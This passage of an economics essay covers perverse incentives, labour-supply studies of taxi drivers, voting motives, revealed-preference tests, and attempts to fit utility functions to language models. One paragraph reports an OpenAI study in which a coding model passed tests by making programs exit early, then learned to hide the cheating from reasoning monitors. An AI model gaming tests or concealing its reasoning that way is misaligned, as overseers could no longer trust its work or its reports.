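A person who wants only money would also farm rats for the bounty, so the farms give no reason to change the utility function. Cutting off a rat's tail and letting the rat go earns the same penny as killing it, and the rat may then produce young with tails of their own. The officials wanted fewer rats but paid for tails, a proxy measure, which is a countable quantity rewarded in place of the desired result. They misjudged what this would make profitable.

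Vann also regards the farms as resistance to colonial rule. Villagers earned the same amount from cheating the French whether they did it for the money or enjoyed it as defiance, so the archive doesn't show which motive they had. It also doesn't show how many of the tails came from farms, because officials counted tails and not live rats. But unlike Landsburg and Leeson, Vann did not go looking for an example of economic theory. He published his research in 2003 and had never heard of "perverse incentives" until the producers of *Freakonomics* phoned him in 2012.

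### Cobras in India

A similar story about India is better known. In the usual version, British officials in Delhi paid for dead cobras, people bred cobras to collect the money, and when the officials found out and stopped paying, the breeders released their snakes. The German economist Horst Siebert named the "cobra effect" after it in 2001.

Friends of Snakes Society's *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson* traces the story through nineteenth-century newspapers and government files. The society found rumours of snake-breeding in Madras, Bengal and Bombay, but none in Delhi, and it found no record anywhere of an actual breeding operation or a prosecution.

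In 1872 the Madras government began paying two annas for each venomous snake. People brought in 74 snakes in March of that year, and a year later the monthly count was 425,057. The government had paid out £15,728 over the year, and in May 1873 it halved the reward and restricted it to cobras. A London newspaper mentioned an allegation that people were breeding cobras, but added that with so much wild land, the supply of snakes to catch seemed unlimited. In 1877 the Bombay government argued that higher rewards would "put a premium on breeding them", but it gave no example of anyone who had bred them.

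Ten years later the same government asked local naturalists about the rumours in two of its districts. Bombay Natural History Society's *Snake-Breeding for the Government Reward* prints their reply, which called breeding for the reward "highly improbable" and said that, as far as the writer knew, cobras had never bred in confinement. The writer thought the rumours came from people who collected snakes' eggs in the jungle and kept them until they hatched, to see whether the young were venomous and worth a reward. In 1891 Sir Joseph Fayrer, a medical adviser to the India Office who wanted more bounties, objected that snakes grow too slowly for breeding to pay. Hansard (1907) records a member of parliament still asking whether rewards encouraged snake charmers to breed snakes. The minister replied that local governments in India usually spent no more than £200 a year on such rewards in total.

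Friends of Snakes Society, a conservation group, wants economists to drop the term "cobra effect", but it quotes the 1887 reply accurately. The lack of records doesn't prove that nobody ever bred a cobra. The naturalists' own journal remarked that district officers often mentioned such rumours and that someone should find out the truth. Still, the Delhi story has no known contemporary source, so economists should stop using it as evidence.

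The Bombay officials reasoned much as an economist might, from a payment to the behaviour it would reward, but they ignored the time and danger involved in breeding snakes. Rats breed within a few months and are fairly safe to handle. Cobras take years to mature and can kill their keeper, and there were plenty of wild ones to catch. The self-interested model therefore predicts that people would farm rats in Hanoi but catch wild cobras in Madras. People have probably repeated the story of cobra farming because it sounds like what the model predicts.

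### An agent with two tasks

The officials in Hanoi could have asked for whole rats, but an employer often can't fix the incentive this way because part of the job is impossible to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out what the employer should do in that case. In one of their examples, a teacher can drill pupils in basic skills, which a test measures, or encourage curiosity and creative thinking, which it doesn't.

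In a simple version of their model:

1. The teacher decides how many hours to spend on drilling, *t*₁, and on everything else, *t*₂.
2. The school pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of *α* for each unit of measured performance, which is *t*₁ plus random error.
3. Teachers like some work for its own sake, so they will do a certain amount for a fixed wage. Beyond that, each extra hour is a burden.
4. The school chooses *α*, knowing how the teacher will respond.

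Suppose a teacher will gladly work 10 hours without a bonus, spending *t*₁ hours drilling pupils for a test and *t*₂ hours encouraging their curiosity. The value to pupils is *t*₁ × *t*₂, so each task is useless without the other. On a fixed wage the teacher does not mind how the hours are divided, so the school can ask for five of each and get a value of 25. If the school adds a bonus for test scores, the teacher loses money by spending any hour on curiosity instead of drilling, and so only drills. Even if the bonus is large enough to get 14 hours of work, the value is 14 × 0 = 0. The best bonus is therefore zero, even though the teacher responds strongly to money and the test may be accurate. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this helps explain why so many employers pay fixed wages.

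Few teachers would abandon half their job so completely. In a less extreme case, where the test measures drilling perfectly, the best bonus is

*α* = *B*₁ − *k* × *B*₂.

Here *B*₁ is the value of another hour of drilling, *B*₂ is the value of another hour of the unmeasured teaching, and *k* is the number of unmeasured hours that each extra hour of drilling displaces. If *B*₁ is $10, *B*₂ is $16 and *k* is 0.5, the school should pay $10 − 0.5 × $16 = $2 an hour. If drilling makes the other teaching easier, *k* is negative and the bonus should be more than $10. An inaccurate test is a reason to pay a smaller bonus, because it makes the teacher's income depend on luck.

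Paul Glewwe, Nauman Ilias and Michael Kremer reported a trial of such bonuses in 2010. In 50 of 100 Kenyan primary schools, teachers could win prizes based on their pupils' test scores. Scores rose on the exams that counted towards the prizes, but not on other exams. Teachers were absent as often as before and set no more homework, but they held more sessions to prepare pupils for the exams. That looks like the displacement in the model. But in a larger trial in India, Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman found in 2011 that pupils also improved in subjects that earned their teachers no bonus, as they would if *k* were negative. The two-task model can accommodate both results, so a school would have to find out what its own teachers would give up before using the model to set a bonus.

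Designers of AI systems have a similar problem. In training, an AI model receives a reward when it scores well on some measure, and researchers call it reward hacking when the model earns the reward without doing what they wanted. In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a model that was learning to write code and found ways to pass the tests without solving the problem, for instance by making the program exit before all the tests had run. When they also penalised the model for writing about cheating in its reasoning, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. OpenAI's announcement compared reward hacking to lying about a birthday in a restaurant to get free cake. The comparison fits the designers' mistake, since the restaurant and the researchers both rewarded a proxy, but it explains motive less well. The diner wants cake, whereas training reinforces whatever behaviour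 earned the reward, and may do so without giving the model any desire for reward.

### Taxi drivers who stop early on good days

Many New York taxi drivers lease a cab for a twelve-hour shift, keep the fares, and go home when they like. In 1997, Colin Camerer, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and Richard Thaler compared the hours on drivers' trip sheets with their average hourly earnings. They found that drivers worked less on days when they earned more per hour, apparently the opposite of what the self-interested agent model predicts. Some of their estimates of the elasticity, the percentage change in hours for each 1 percent rise in the wage, were close to −1, which would mean that a driver takes home about the same amount every day. The researchers inferred that drivers aim for a daily income target and quit once they reach it.

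Such a target costs drivers money. Suppose a driver earns $25 an hour on a busy day and $20 on a slow one. With a target of $200, the driver works 8 hours on the busy day and 10 on the slow day, and makes $400. Swapping the hours gives 250 + 160 = $410 for the same 18 hours of work, so someone who cares only about money and leisure should swap them. The income-target account therefore changes the utility function, but leaves the drivers as selfish as economic man. Falling short of the target feels like a loss, so a dollar below it matters much more to them than a dollar above it. The pattern was stronger among inexperienced drivers, so it may instead have been a mistake that drivers learned to avoid with experience.

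Henry Farber, a labour economist, doubted that the pattern was real. One problem is division bias. Hourly earnings are the day's income divided by hours, so if a driver makes $200 in 8 hours but the trip sheet shows 10, the day appears both longer and worse paid than it was. Enough errors like this would make hours and wages seem to move in opposite directions. Camerer and his co-authors had tried to avoid the problem by predicting each driver's wage from other drivers' earnings on the same day. Farber objected that something about the day itself, such as the weather, could affect both wages and everyone's willingness to work, as Thakral and Tô (2021) explain in *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points*. He also disputed the assumption that wages stay roughly constant within a day.

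Farber, in *Is Tomorrow Another Day?* (2005), argued that one good day barely changes a person's wealth, so the hours a driver has already worked should affect the decision to stop much more than the money earned. He therefore modelled the driver's choice to stop or carry on after each trip, letting the probability of stopping depend on hours so far, income so far, and other factors such as time and place. In the trip sheets of 21 drivers, an extra $100 raised the probability of stopping after 8.5 hours by 1.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.5. This estimate is consistent with income having no effect, but with so few drivers it is also consistent with a moderate effect.

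Farber then tested targets directly in *Reference-Dependent Preferences and Labor Supply* (2008). He found that a driver might have a target on a given day, but that most shifts ended before the driver reached it. The target also varied too much from day to day for an economist to predict. For both reasons, targets explain little about when drivers end their shifts.

Vincent Crawford and Juanjuan Meng used Farber's data in 2011 to argue that the targets were not arbitrary. They assumed that drivers have one target for income and another for hours, both equal to what the driver expects from experience. Drivers work until they have reached both, reaching the income target first on days that begin well and the hours target first on days that begin badly. This model fitted the data better than one with a single unknown target. It also implied that drivers would work more on days when they expected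 high earnings, because the expectation raises the income target, and that only surprises would make them quit early. Fixing the targets from past shifts made the theory testable, because an economist could work out a driver's targets before the shift began.

From 2009, meters in New York cabs automatically recorded every trip. Farber used five years of these records in *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain* (2014) and found that drivers generally worked more when earnings rose, whether or not they could have anticipated the rise. Thakral and Tô note that, in the published version, he still found negative elasticities for a third of day-shift drivers and a seventh of night-shift drivers, meaning that they worked less when earnings rose.

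Thakral and Tô used the records for 2013, which cover more than 5.8 million usable shifts by over 37,000 drivers. They allowed the effect of income to vary with the hour of the shift and each driver to have a separate stopping pattern. The table gives their comparison of estimates for a driver who has worked 8.5 hours.

| Study | Change in the probability of stopping if earnings so far are 10% higher |
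|---|---|
| Farber, 2005 | +1.2% (95% interval −2.0% to +4.4%) |
| Farber, 2015, day shifts | +9.1% |
| Farber, 2015, night shifts | +0.7% |
| Thakral and Tô, 2021 | +3.0% (95% interval 2.7% to 3.4%) |

These are proportional changes. About 13.2 percent of drivers who finish a trip at that point go home, and another $26 in earnings raises the share to about 13.6 percent. Ten more minutes of work raises it by more than twice as much. Income has some effect, but too little to suggest that these drivers quit when they reach a fixed sum.

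An extra 10 percent earned in the eighth hour raised the probability of stopping by about 10 percent, while the same amount earned in the first four hours had almost no effect. This timing would not matter to a driver with a fixed daily target, so Thakral and Tô conclude that the target moves during the day. They estimate that it adjusts to about 40 percent of a surprise in earnings within an hour and 90 percent within four hours, so a driver who had a lucky morning has got used to it by the afternoon. A driver whose target adjusted instantly would behave as standard theory predicts, and the fixed target that Camerer and his co-authors proposed is the case in which it never adjusts.

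In *Rethinking Reference Dependence*, Buchholz, Shum and Xu (2025) explain the same facts without an income target. They examined nearly 28 million trips from the summer of 2012. Drivers take more breaks as a shift goes on, so average hourly earnings are lower in long shifts. This could produce the negative elasticities reported in 1997 even if drivers ignored their income. Late in a shift, a burst of income often comes from a long trip to Queens or the Bronx, where the next passenger is hard to find. It makes sense to go home after such a trip because the driver can expect to earn little in the next hour. Buchholz and colleagues simulated drivers who care only about money and time and who look ahead in this way. The simulated data showed both the negative elasticity and the stronger effect of recent income.

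This corrects the incentive analysis without changing the utility function. But reproducing the pattern with a model that has no income targets doesn't show that real drivers have none. The two teams also disagree about what follows high earnings. Buchholz and colleagues find that poor earnings follow a lucrative long trip, while Thakral and Tô find that, after controlling for time and weather, a good hour is usually followed by another. Thakral and Tô also controlled for the neighbourhood where each trip ended, which should remove much of the effect of being stranded in Queens. *Taxi Drivers’ Response to Cancellations and No-Shows*, by Duong, Chu and Yao, used these events in Singapore as a source of bad luck for drivers and found support for income targets.

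In *Labor Supply among Homeless Street-Paper Sellers*, Ekman, Jakobsson and Kotsadam (2026) first analysed past sales of a Stockholm street paper much as the early taxi studies had analysed shifts. They found a large negative elasticity that seemed to show income targeting, but much of it came from division bias. Then 109 sellers watched a coin toss that decided whether they would get a 25 percent bonus on electronic sales of the October issue or the November one. Those with the October bonus sold more papers in October. The comparison may exaggerate the effect, because sellers waiting for the November bonus had a reason to save their energy. The bonus also gave poor sellers more cash to buy stock. Ekman and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence against income targets, not as an exact measure of how much extra work a higher wage produces.

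In *Towards an Understanding of Reference-Dependent Labour Supply*, Andersen, Brandon and colleagues (2025) paid market vendors in India an hourly supplement for two days. The vendors did not change their hours on the first day, but on the second they worked about ten minutes longer for each extra 10 rupees an hour, an amount roughly equal to their normal hourly earnings. In a separate experiment, a foreign customer paid some vendors 500 rupees one morning for a packet of betel nuts that normally cost 17. These vendors made about a week's income from the sale, but were no more likely than other vendors to go home early. This rules out a fixed daily target that includes windfalls, but is compatible with Thakral and Tô's moving target, since the money came early enough in the day for vendors to get used to it.

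Later evidence has not supported the strict 1997 claim that taxi drivers work until they earn a set sum. People mostly work more when their pay rises temporarily. Economists still disagree about whether recent earnings make drivers stop for a psychological reason or because those earnings help them predict what they would make in the next hour. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving drivers random bonuses late in a shift, since these would carry no information about the next fare.

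### Why people vote

Voting costs time, and one vote almost never decides a national election. In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), the economist Anthony Downs treated voting as a choice like any other. A person gains

*pB* − *C*

by voting, where *p* is the probability that their vote decides the result, *B* is how much better off they would be if their side won, and *C* is the cost of voting. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that in the American presidential election of 2008, *p* was about 1 in 10 million in the states where a vote mattered most, and 1 in 60 million on average. If a voter in one of the best-placed states would gain $5,000 from a victory, *pB* is a twentieth of a cent. If going to the polls costs $10 worth of time, *B* would have to be $100 million to justify it. Yet more than 130 million people voted.

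A better account of the incentives helps only a little in explaining why people vote. If everyone reasoned like this and stayed at home, a single vote would decide the election, so universal abstention is not an equilibrium. But Thomas Palfrey and Howard Rosenthal showed in 1985 that in a large electorate, where people are unsure how burdensome others find voting, almost nobody who finds it burdensome will vote.

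In 1968 the political scientists William Riker and Peter Ordeshook added a term for the satisfaction of voting itself:

*R* = *pB* − *C* + *D*.

*D* is often called duty, though Riker and Ordeshook also included the pleasure of supporting a party and of taking part. With *pB* near zero, a person votes if *D* is greater than *C*. Like the tipper's discomfort *g*, *D* can be set to fit any choice, with a higher value for someone who votes and a lower one for someone who doesn't. Riker and Ordeshook improved on this by using survey questions to measure people's sense of duty, and found that those who scored higher were more likely to vote. But someone who has voted for years may report a sense of duty to explain the habit.

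Another change to the utility function gives *B* a different meaning. Edlin, Gelman and Noah Kaplan pointed out in 2007 that a voter may care about the whole country. Suppose a voter thinks the better candidate would make each of 300 million people $10 better off, and values a stranger's dollar at 10 cents. Then *B* is $300 million, and at odds of 1 in 10 million, *pB* is $30. The hypothesis predicts that people will vote for what they think is good for the country, even if it leaves them somewhat worse off. It also predicts low turnout where the result is certain. That prediction fits the evidence less well, since most eligible Americans vote in presidential elections even in many states that one party is sure to win. Turnout is usually higher in close races, but campaigns also spend more money and knock on more doors there, so turnout records alone can't show whether voters are responding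 to *p*.

Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer found a way to vary part of *D* without changing anything else. American states publish lists of who voted, but not how they voted. Before a Michigan primary in August 2006, the three political scientists sent one of four letters to each of about 80,000 households and nothing to another 100,000.

| Letter | Turnout |
|---|---|
| None | 29.7% |
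| A reminder that voting is a civic duty | 31.5% |
| The same, and researchers will be studying whether you vote | 32.2% |
| The same reminder, with your household's own voting record | 34.5% |
| The same reminder, with your household's record and your neighbours' | 37.8% |

The last letter promised an updated chart after the election, so neighbours would find out who had stayed at home. None of the letters affected the chance of deciding the election, the value of winning or the time it took to vote. If *D* were only a private sense of duty, showing people their neighbours' records should have raised turnout no more than the reminder did. The last letter raised it by 8.1 percentage points, more than four times as much as the reminder. The letters did change one consequence of staying at home, since others would know, but this matters only to people who care what others think or fear what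 they might do.

In everyday life nobody sends such a chart, so the experiment doesn't show how many people vote for this reason when left alone. Stefano DellaVigna, John List, Ulrike Malmendier and Gautam Rao addressed this in *Voting to Tell Others* (2017). They started from the fact that friends, relatives and colleagues ask whether one voted. Let *N* be the number of times someone expects to be asked, *s* the good feeling from truthfully saying yes, *h* the (usually negative) feeling from admitting no, and *L* the discomfort of lying. Someone who stays at home can admit it or lie, and picks whichever feels better, so the social reward for voting is

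*N* × [*s* − max(*h*, *s* − *L*)].

In an invented example, *N* is 5, *s* is $1 and *h* is −$2. If *L* is $4, a non-voter would rather admit the truth than lie, and the reward for voting is 5 × ($1 + $2) = $15. If *L* is $1, a non-voter would lie, and the reward falls to $5. If *L* is zero, the reward is zero, and nobody votes for this reason. Unlike *D*, the reward depends on quantities that an economist can measure separately.

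To measure them, the four economists sent interviewers to homes near Chicago in 2011. They knew from public records who had voted the previous year. Some households received a flyer the day before announcing a survey, while others received one that also said the survey would ask whether they had voted. Non-voters were less likely to open the door if they knew about the question. By varying the payment and length of the survey, the researchers could estimate the monetary value of avoiding it. Interviewers told some people at the door that the survey would be eight minutes shorter if they said they had not voted. Very few voters lied to save the time, but the offer led some non-voters to admit that they had not voted.

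Respondents said that people had asked them about their vote roughly five times. Under plausible assumptions about the cost of lying, voting in order to tell others was worth between $5 and $15. That is about what half an hour of a voter's time is worth, so the motive could be enough to make many people vote, though those who never expect to be asked must have another reason. DellaVigna and his co-authors also tested the prediction by telling some households before an election that someone would come afterwards to ask whether they had voted. Turnout rose slightly, but by too little to rule out chance. One more question from a stranger adds only a fifth to the number of times a typical person expects to be asked, so the theory predicts a small effect, which would take a much larger experiment to detect.

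## Inferring a utility function from choices, in people and in AI models

DellaVigna and his co-authors proposed a motive for voting and then measured its parts. With revealed preference, an economist instead starts from what someone chose and infers what they prefer. Sometimes no utility function could have produced the choices, but more often many could have, and the economist needs some further reason to pick one.

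### A test for contradictions

Suppose a shopper spends $12 a week on apples and bread, and the two prices swap after the first week.

| | Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | Basket bought | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 5 loaves | $9 |
| Week 2 | $2 | $1 | 5 apples, 2 loaves | $9 |

In week 1 the shopper could have bought the week 2 basket and spent the remaining $3 on more food. If they like more food, they must prefer the week 1 basket. By the same reasoning, their choice in week 2 means they prefer the week 2 basket. No utility function fits both choices, because each basket would need a higher score than the other.

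A shopper can buy different things at different prices without contradiction. Someone who bought 8 apples and 2 loaves in week 1, then 2 apples and 8 loaves in week 2, would also have spent $12 each week. But each basket would have cost $18 in the other week, so this shopper never turned down one basket for the other.

A basket is revealed preferred to another if the person chose it when the other cost no more, and strictly revealed preferred if the other cost less. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids cycles. If basket 1 is revealed preferred to basket 2, basket 2 to basket 3, and so on up to basket *n*, then basket *n* must not be strictly revealed preferred to basket 1 (Echenique 2019, *New Developments in Revealed Preference Theory*).

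Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that this test misses nothing. If a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP, some utility function explains all of them. If the list violates GARP, none does, apart from trivial functions such as one that gives every basket the same score. His theorem turns the question into a search for numbers. Each purchase *k* gets a utility level *V*ₖ and a positive value *λ*ₖ for an extra dollar, and for every pair of purchases *j* and *k* they must satisfy

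*V*ₖ ≤ *V*ⱼ + *λ*ⱼ × (cost of basket *k* at the prices of purchase *j* − amount spent on purchase *j*).

For the first shopper, this gives *V*₁ ≤ *V*₂ − 3*λ*₂ and *V*₂ ≤ *V*₁ − 3*λ*₁. Adding these inequalities gives 0 ≤ −3(*λ*₁ + *λ*₂), which is impossible. For the second shopper, the brackets equal +6 instead of −3, so setting both *V*s to 0 and both *λ*s to 1 satisfies both inequalities.

The theorem also guarantees that the function can rise with every good and show diminishing returns, so assuming both properties doesn't rule out any choices that a looser theory would allow. But it doesn't supply a unique function, and it takes the list of goods as given. If the shopper had guests in week 1, "bread for guests" and "bread for myself" might count as different goods. The contradiction would then disappear, as Maurice's circle did when staying at home was counted as two outcomes.

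People make mistakes, so economists also measure how costly a violation is. Afriat's efficiency index shrinks every budget by the same proportion until the contradictions vanish. For the first shopper, this happens when the budget is cut from $12 to $9, giving a score of 0.75. The shopper may therefore be wasting up to a quarter of their money.

### Generosity that passes the test

The same test can be applied to goods other than food, including goods that go to someone else. In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) treated money for oneself and money for a stranger as two goods, and varied the price of giving in a dictator game. They gave 176 economics students tokens to divide with an anonymous partner. In one question, students divided 60 tokens, each worth 10 cents to the student or 20 cents to the partner, so a student could keep $6, give the partner $12, or choose a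 split in between. Most students answered eight such questions, and a last group of 34 answered eleven.

Students gave more when giving was cheaper. On average, they passed on 20 percent of their tokens when each dollar given cost them $3, and 32 percent when it cost them 33 cents. Of the 176 students, 158 satisfied GARP exactly, and only three had an efficiency score below 0.95. The test was reasonably demanding, because 78 percent of simulated students who chose at random failed it with eight questions, and 95 percent failed it with eleven.

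Forty students kept everything every time, a pattern that passes the test automatically. Among the other 136 students, 133 still scored at least 0.95, so generosity is compatible with maximising a utility function. But the students did not all maximise the same function. Twenty-five always made the two payments equal. Another eleven gave the tokens to whoever would get more from them, even when this left the student with nothing. Fehr and Schmidt's formula cannot describe those eleven, because it counts having less than the other person as a loss.

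Andreoni and Miller used the fitted functions to predict average gifts in several other dictator experiments, with good results. They left out two studies in which even the experimenter could not see who gave what. Average gifts in those studies were 9 and 15 percent, compared with 23 percent among their own students when giving a dollar cost a dollar. A person can therefore choose consistently across eleven prices and still act differently under other rules, as List's dictators did when they could also take money.

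The last group of 34 students also faced fixed divisions of points and chose only what a point was worth, up to 10 cents. When the student had 10 points and the partner had 130, choosing 10 cents paid the student $1 and the partner $13, while choosing 6 cents paid them 60 cents and $7.80. Eight of the 34 chose less than the maximum at least once, mostly when they had far fewer points than their partner. Like responders who reject low offers, they gave up money to reduce someone else's. A conventional utility function fits the choices of four of the eight if the partner's money can lower the student's utility.

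### Stricter theories of choice

GARP is a weak requirement because it allows almost any increasing utility function. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) tested a series of stricter theories on data that Ahn and colleagues had collected for a 2014 study. Each of 154 people divided a budget among three accounts 50 times, at prices that changed each time. Only one account would pay out. Participants knew that one particular account had a one in three chance of paying, but not how the remaining two thirds was split between the other two. Daniel Ellsberg had argued in 1961 that people dislike unknown odds like these, whereas Savage's theory requires them to act as if they had assigned a probability to each account.

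| Theory | Exact fit | Efficiency score above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Any utility function that rises with every payment | 20 people | Between 75% and 90% |
| Also respects the known odds and treats the two uncertain accounts alike | 1 | 68.2% |
| Also treats all three accounts as equally likely | 0 | 44.8% |
| Expected utility with equal odds | 0 | 28.6% |

Only 13 percent of people made choices that fit any utility function exactly, a much smaller share than among the students who shared tokens. But they made 50 choices among three accounts, which gave them many more chances to contradict themselves than the students had in eight choices between two goods. The violations were also small, with a median efficiency score of about 0.96 for the loosest theory.

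One participant put nearly equal amounts in the two uncertain accounts in almost every round, whatever they cost, so that it didn't matter which of the two paid out. They scored 0.94 on the loosest theory and 0.93 on the next, but only 0.66 on expected utility. An economist who insisted on expected utility would conclude that the participant might be wasting a third of their money. The second theory in the table allows for a dislike of unknown odds, which removes about four fifths of that apparent waste.

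To test one form of this dislike, Dembo and colleagues used the formula

*U* = ⅓*u*(known) + ⅔[*α* × *u*(worse) + (1 − *α*) × *u*(better)].

"Known" is the payment from the account with known odds, and "worse" and "better" are the smaller and larger payments from the other two. Setting *α* to ½ gives expected utility, and a higher *α* gives more weight to bad luck. This formula described 43 percent of people better than the theory that only requires treating the accounts as equally likely, and that theory did better for 45 percent. Simulated people who made random errors did not produce the same pattern, which is evidence that many participants really disliked unknown odds.

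However, unknown odds are not the main reason people depart from expected utility. In a parallel experiment, 168 people knew that all three accounts were equally likely, and their scores for expected utility were about the same as those of people who didn't know the odds.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

An efficiency score counts every departure from a theory as waste, on the assumption that people try to maximise something and mostly succeed. If they can also make systematic mistakes, their choices reveal much less about their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, analysed this problem for AI systems that learn human goals by watching people. They model a person as a goal, represented by a reward function, and a decision procedure that turns the goal into behaviour. Any goal can fit any behaviour,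 because the decision procedure might ignore the goal.

Suppose a responder in the ultimatum game refuses $2 out of $10. At least three pairs of goals and decision procedures fit the refusal.

| Goal | Decision procedure | Score for accepting $2 | Score for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own money, minus half the amount by which the responder is behind | Picks the higher score | 2 − 3 = −1 | 0 |
| Own money only | Should pick the higher score, but wrongly refuses anything below $2.50 | 2 | 0 |
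| The first goal with its sign reversed | Picks the lower score | 1 | 0 |

The responder is rational and values fairness in the first row, wants money but makes an error in the second, and reliably works against their own goal in the third. All three rows predict the same answer to every offer up to half, so watching more of these games cannot show which one is correct. An economist who only wants to predict the answers can use any of the three.

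The difference affects how an assistant should bargain on the responder's behalf. If it cannot get a better offer, it should reject anything below $2.50 under the first goal and accept any positive sum under the second. Under the third, it should try to get the whole $10 for the proposer.

The third row looks contrived, and scientists usually prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the complexity of each pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing the goal and telling the procedure to minimise instead of maximise adds only a few characters to the program, so the pair with the opposite goal is about as simple as the original.

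Some empty explanations are among the simplest of all:

- The person has no goal, and the procedure just produces their behaviour.
- The person's goal is to do whatever they in fact do, and they pursue it perfectly.
- The person's goal is to do anything else, and they fail perfectly.

Any correct pair must reproduce the person's behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. Each of these explanations adds only a line or two to that shortest program.

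These results assume a programming language in which simple operations, such as reversing a sign, have short programs. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the true pair is more complicated than the empty ones. They reason that a true account must specify which choices were mistakes and how serious they were, and that behaviour alone does not contain this information. Even if the conjecture is wrong, simplicity cannot distinguish the true goal from its opposite.

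### What the remedies assume

People often agree on what another person's goals are, so they must share assumptions that go beyond the behaviour they see. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and describe several that researchers have built into their methods.

| Method | Added assumption |
|---|---|
| Treat each choice as what the person wanted | People do not make mistakes |
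| Treat better options as more likely, but not certain, to be chosen | Mistakes are random, and costly ones are rarer |
| Allow for particular biases, such as short-sighted planning | The list of biases is correct |
| Learn how people decide from tasks where their goal is known | They decide in the same way elsewhere |
| Examine the process that produced the choice | The observer knows what its internal quantities mean |

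Models that treat mistakes as random usually make the probability of a choice proportional to *e* raised to its value. If a responder refuses $2 in nine games out of ten, this implies that refusing is worth ln 9, or about 2.2 units, more than accepting. The result is the same whether the responder hates unfairness or keeps making the same error. Modeling a list of specific biases avoids this problem only if the list includes that error.

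Reminding responders that their partner will never return distinguishes between the explanations only if people correct their mistakes once they understand them. That assumption is reasonable, but the choices cannot establish it. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which choices in Allais's lotteries were rational. Respondents disagreed, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

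Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the last method with a poker player, Alice, who calls Bob's bet with a very strong hand. She may want to win his money or to flatter him by losing. If Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above half, she wants the money. If she estimates it from Bob's confident manner and calls when it is below half, she wants to lose. Looking inside her decision process would show which she wants, if the observer could identify the part that represents her chance of winning.

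### Language models as economic subjects

Researchers can inspect an AI model's internal quantities more easily than a poker player's, and they can repeat the same question thousands of times. In 2023 the economist John Horton proposed using language models as simulated people, which he called *homo silicus*, to try out experiments before running them on humans. He gave GPT-3 models sharing games and sometimes instructed them to care only about fairness, only about the total payment, or only about their own payment. The most capable model changed its choices to match. This showed that it could follow a description of a motive, but not that it had one of its own.

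In the same year, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budget problems about risk, time, food and sharing money. Its average efficiency scores were above 0.997 in every area, higher than those of human subjects in comparable experiments. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that these tests used only two goods and relatively few budgets. A model could get a perfect score by following a simple rule, such as always making two payments equal. The same paper reports a 2025 study by Wen in which telling models to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert made them substantially less consistent.

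To apply the test to a language model, researchers must also decide what counts as a choice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that researchers treat the prompt as a budget and the generated text as the chosen basket. It concludes that the results depend on the prompt, the model and its version, and the kind of decision.

### Utilities fitted to forced choices

The most prominent attempt to find a language model's own utility function, *Utility Engineering* (2025), used choices between pairs of events rather than choices under a budget. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 descriptions of possible events, from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed each of 23 models two events at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked most questions ten times and presented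 each pair in both orders.

Answers varied, so the researchers gave each outcome *x* an average utility *μ*(*x*) and a variance *σ*²(*x*), and assumed that

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have averages of 1 and 0 and variances of 1, the formula predicts that the model will pick the first about 76 percent of the time. The researchers fitted the numbers to some answers and used them to predict others.

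Utility functions fitted the choices of larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples contained a preference cycle. When the researchers asked open-ended questions instead of offering two options, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. The researchers could also partly predict the fitted utilities from the models' internal activity. They concluded that value systems had emerged in these models.

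Exchange rates between lives attracted more attention than the other results. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve *U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b* to a model's choices about saving *N* people. In the curves for OpenAI's GPT-4o, roughly ten lives in the United States had the same utility as one in Japan.

This calculation can produce a large ratio from a slight preference. If *a* is the same for two countries, the exchange rate is *e* raised to the difference in *b* divided by *a*. Suppose *a* is 0.1, the difference in *b* is 0.23 and every variance is 1. A model choosing between equal numbers of lives would favour one country only 56 percent of the time, but the exchange rate would be ten to one. A ratio of ten can therefore reflect either a strong preference between countries or a weak response to the number of people saved.

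### Wording, order and the missing neutral answer

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether wording produced their results. They translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, added typos, changed the labels, and placed the questions after long passages about software. The fitted utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed highly correlated across these changes.

The order of the options did matter when a model had no clear preference. GPT-4o then tended to answer "A" whichever option came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". The researchers interpreted this as a way of expressing indifference when the question did not allow it. Averaging over both orders turns a constant "A" into a 50–50 split, and this made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices. That result supports their interpretation, but it also shows that a single answer can be misleading.

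None of those checks let the model decline to choose. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the country comparison with a five-point scale that included a neutral option, and GPT-4o consistently valued lives equally across nationalities. Without the neutral option, its answers again differed by country. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested 24 models and let them answer that they had no preference or that it depended. When asked directly about their preferences, the models gave one of these answers 48.2 to 100 percent of the time.

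Developers train models to be even-handed, so a model might choose a neutral option and still lean one way in other settings. "It depends" can also be a sensible response to a question with too little detail. But the neutral answers weaken the case for reading the exchange rates as a settled ranking of lives, because the rates came from choices in a format that could not record equality as an answer.

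### Preferred outcomes as incentives

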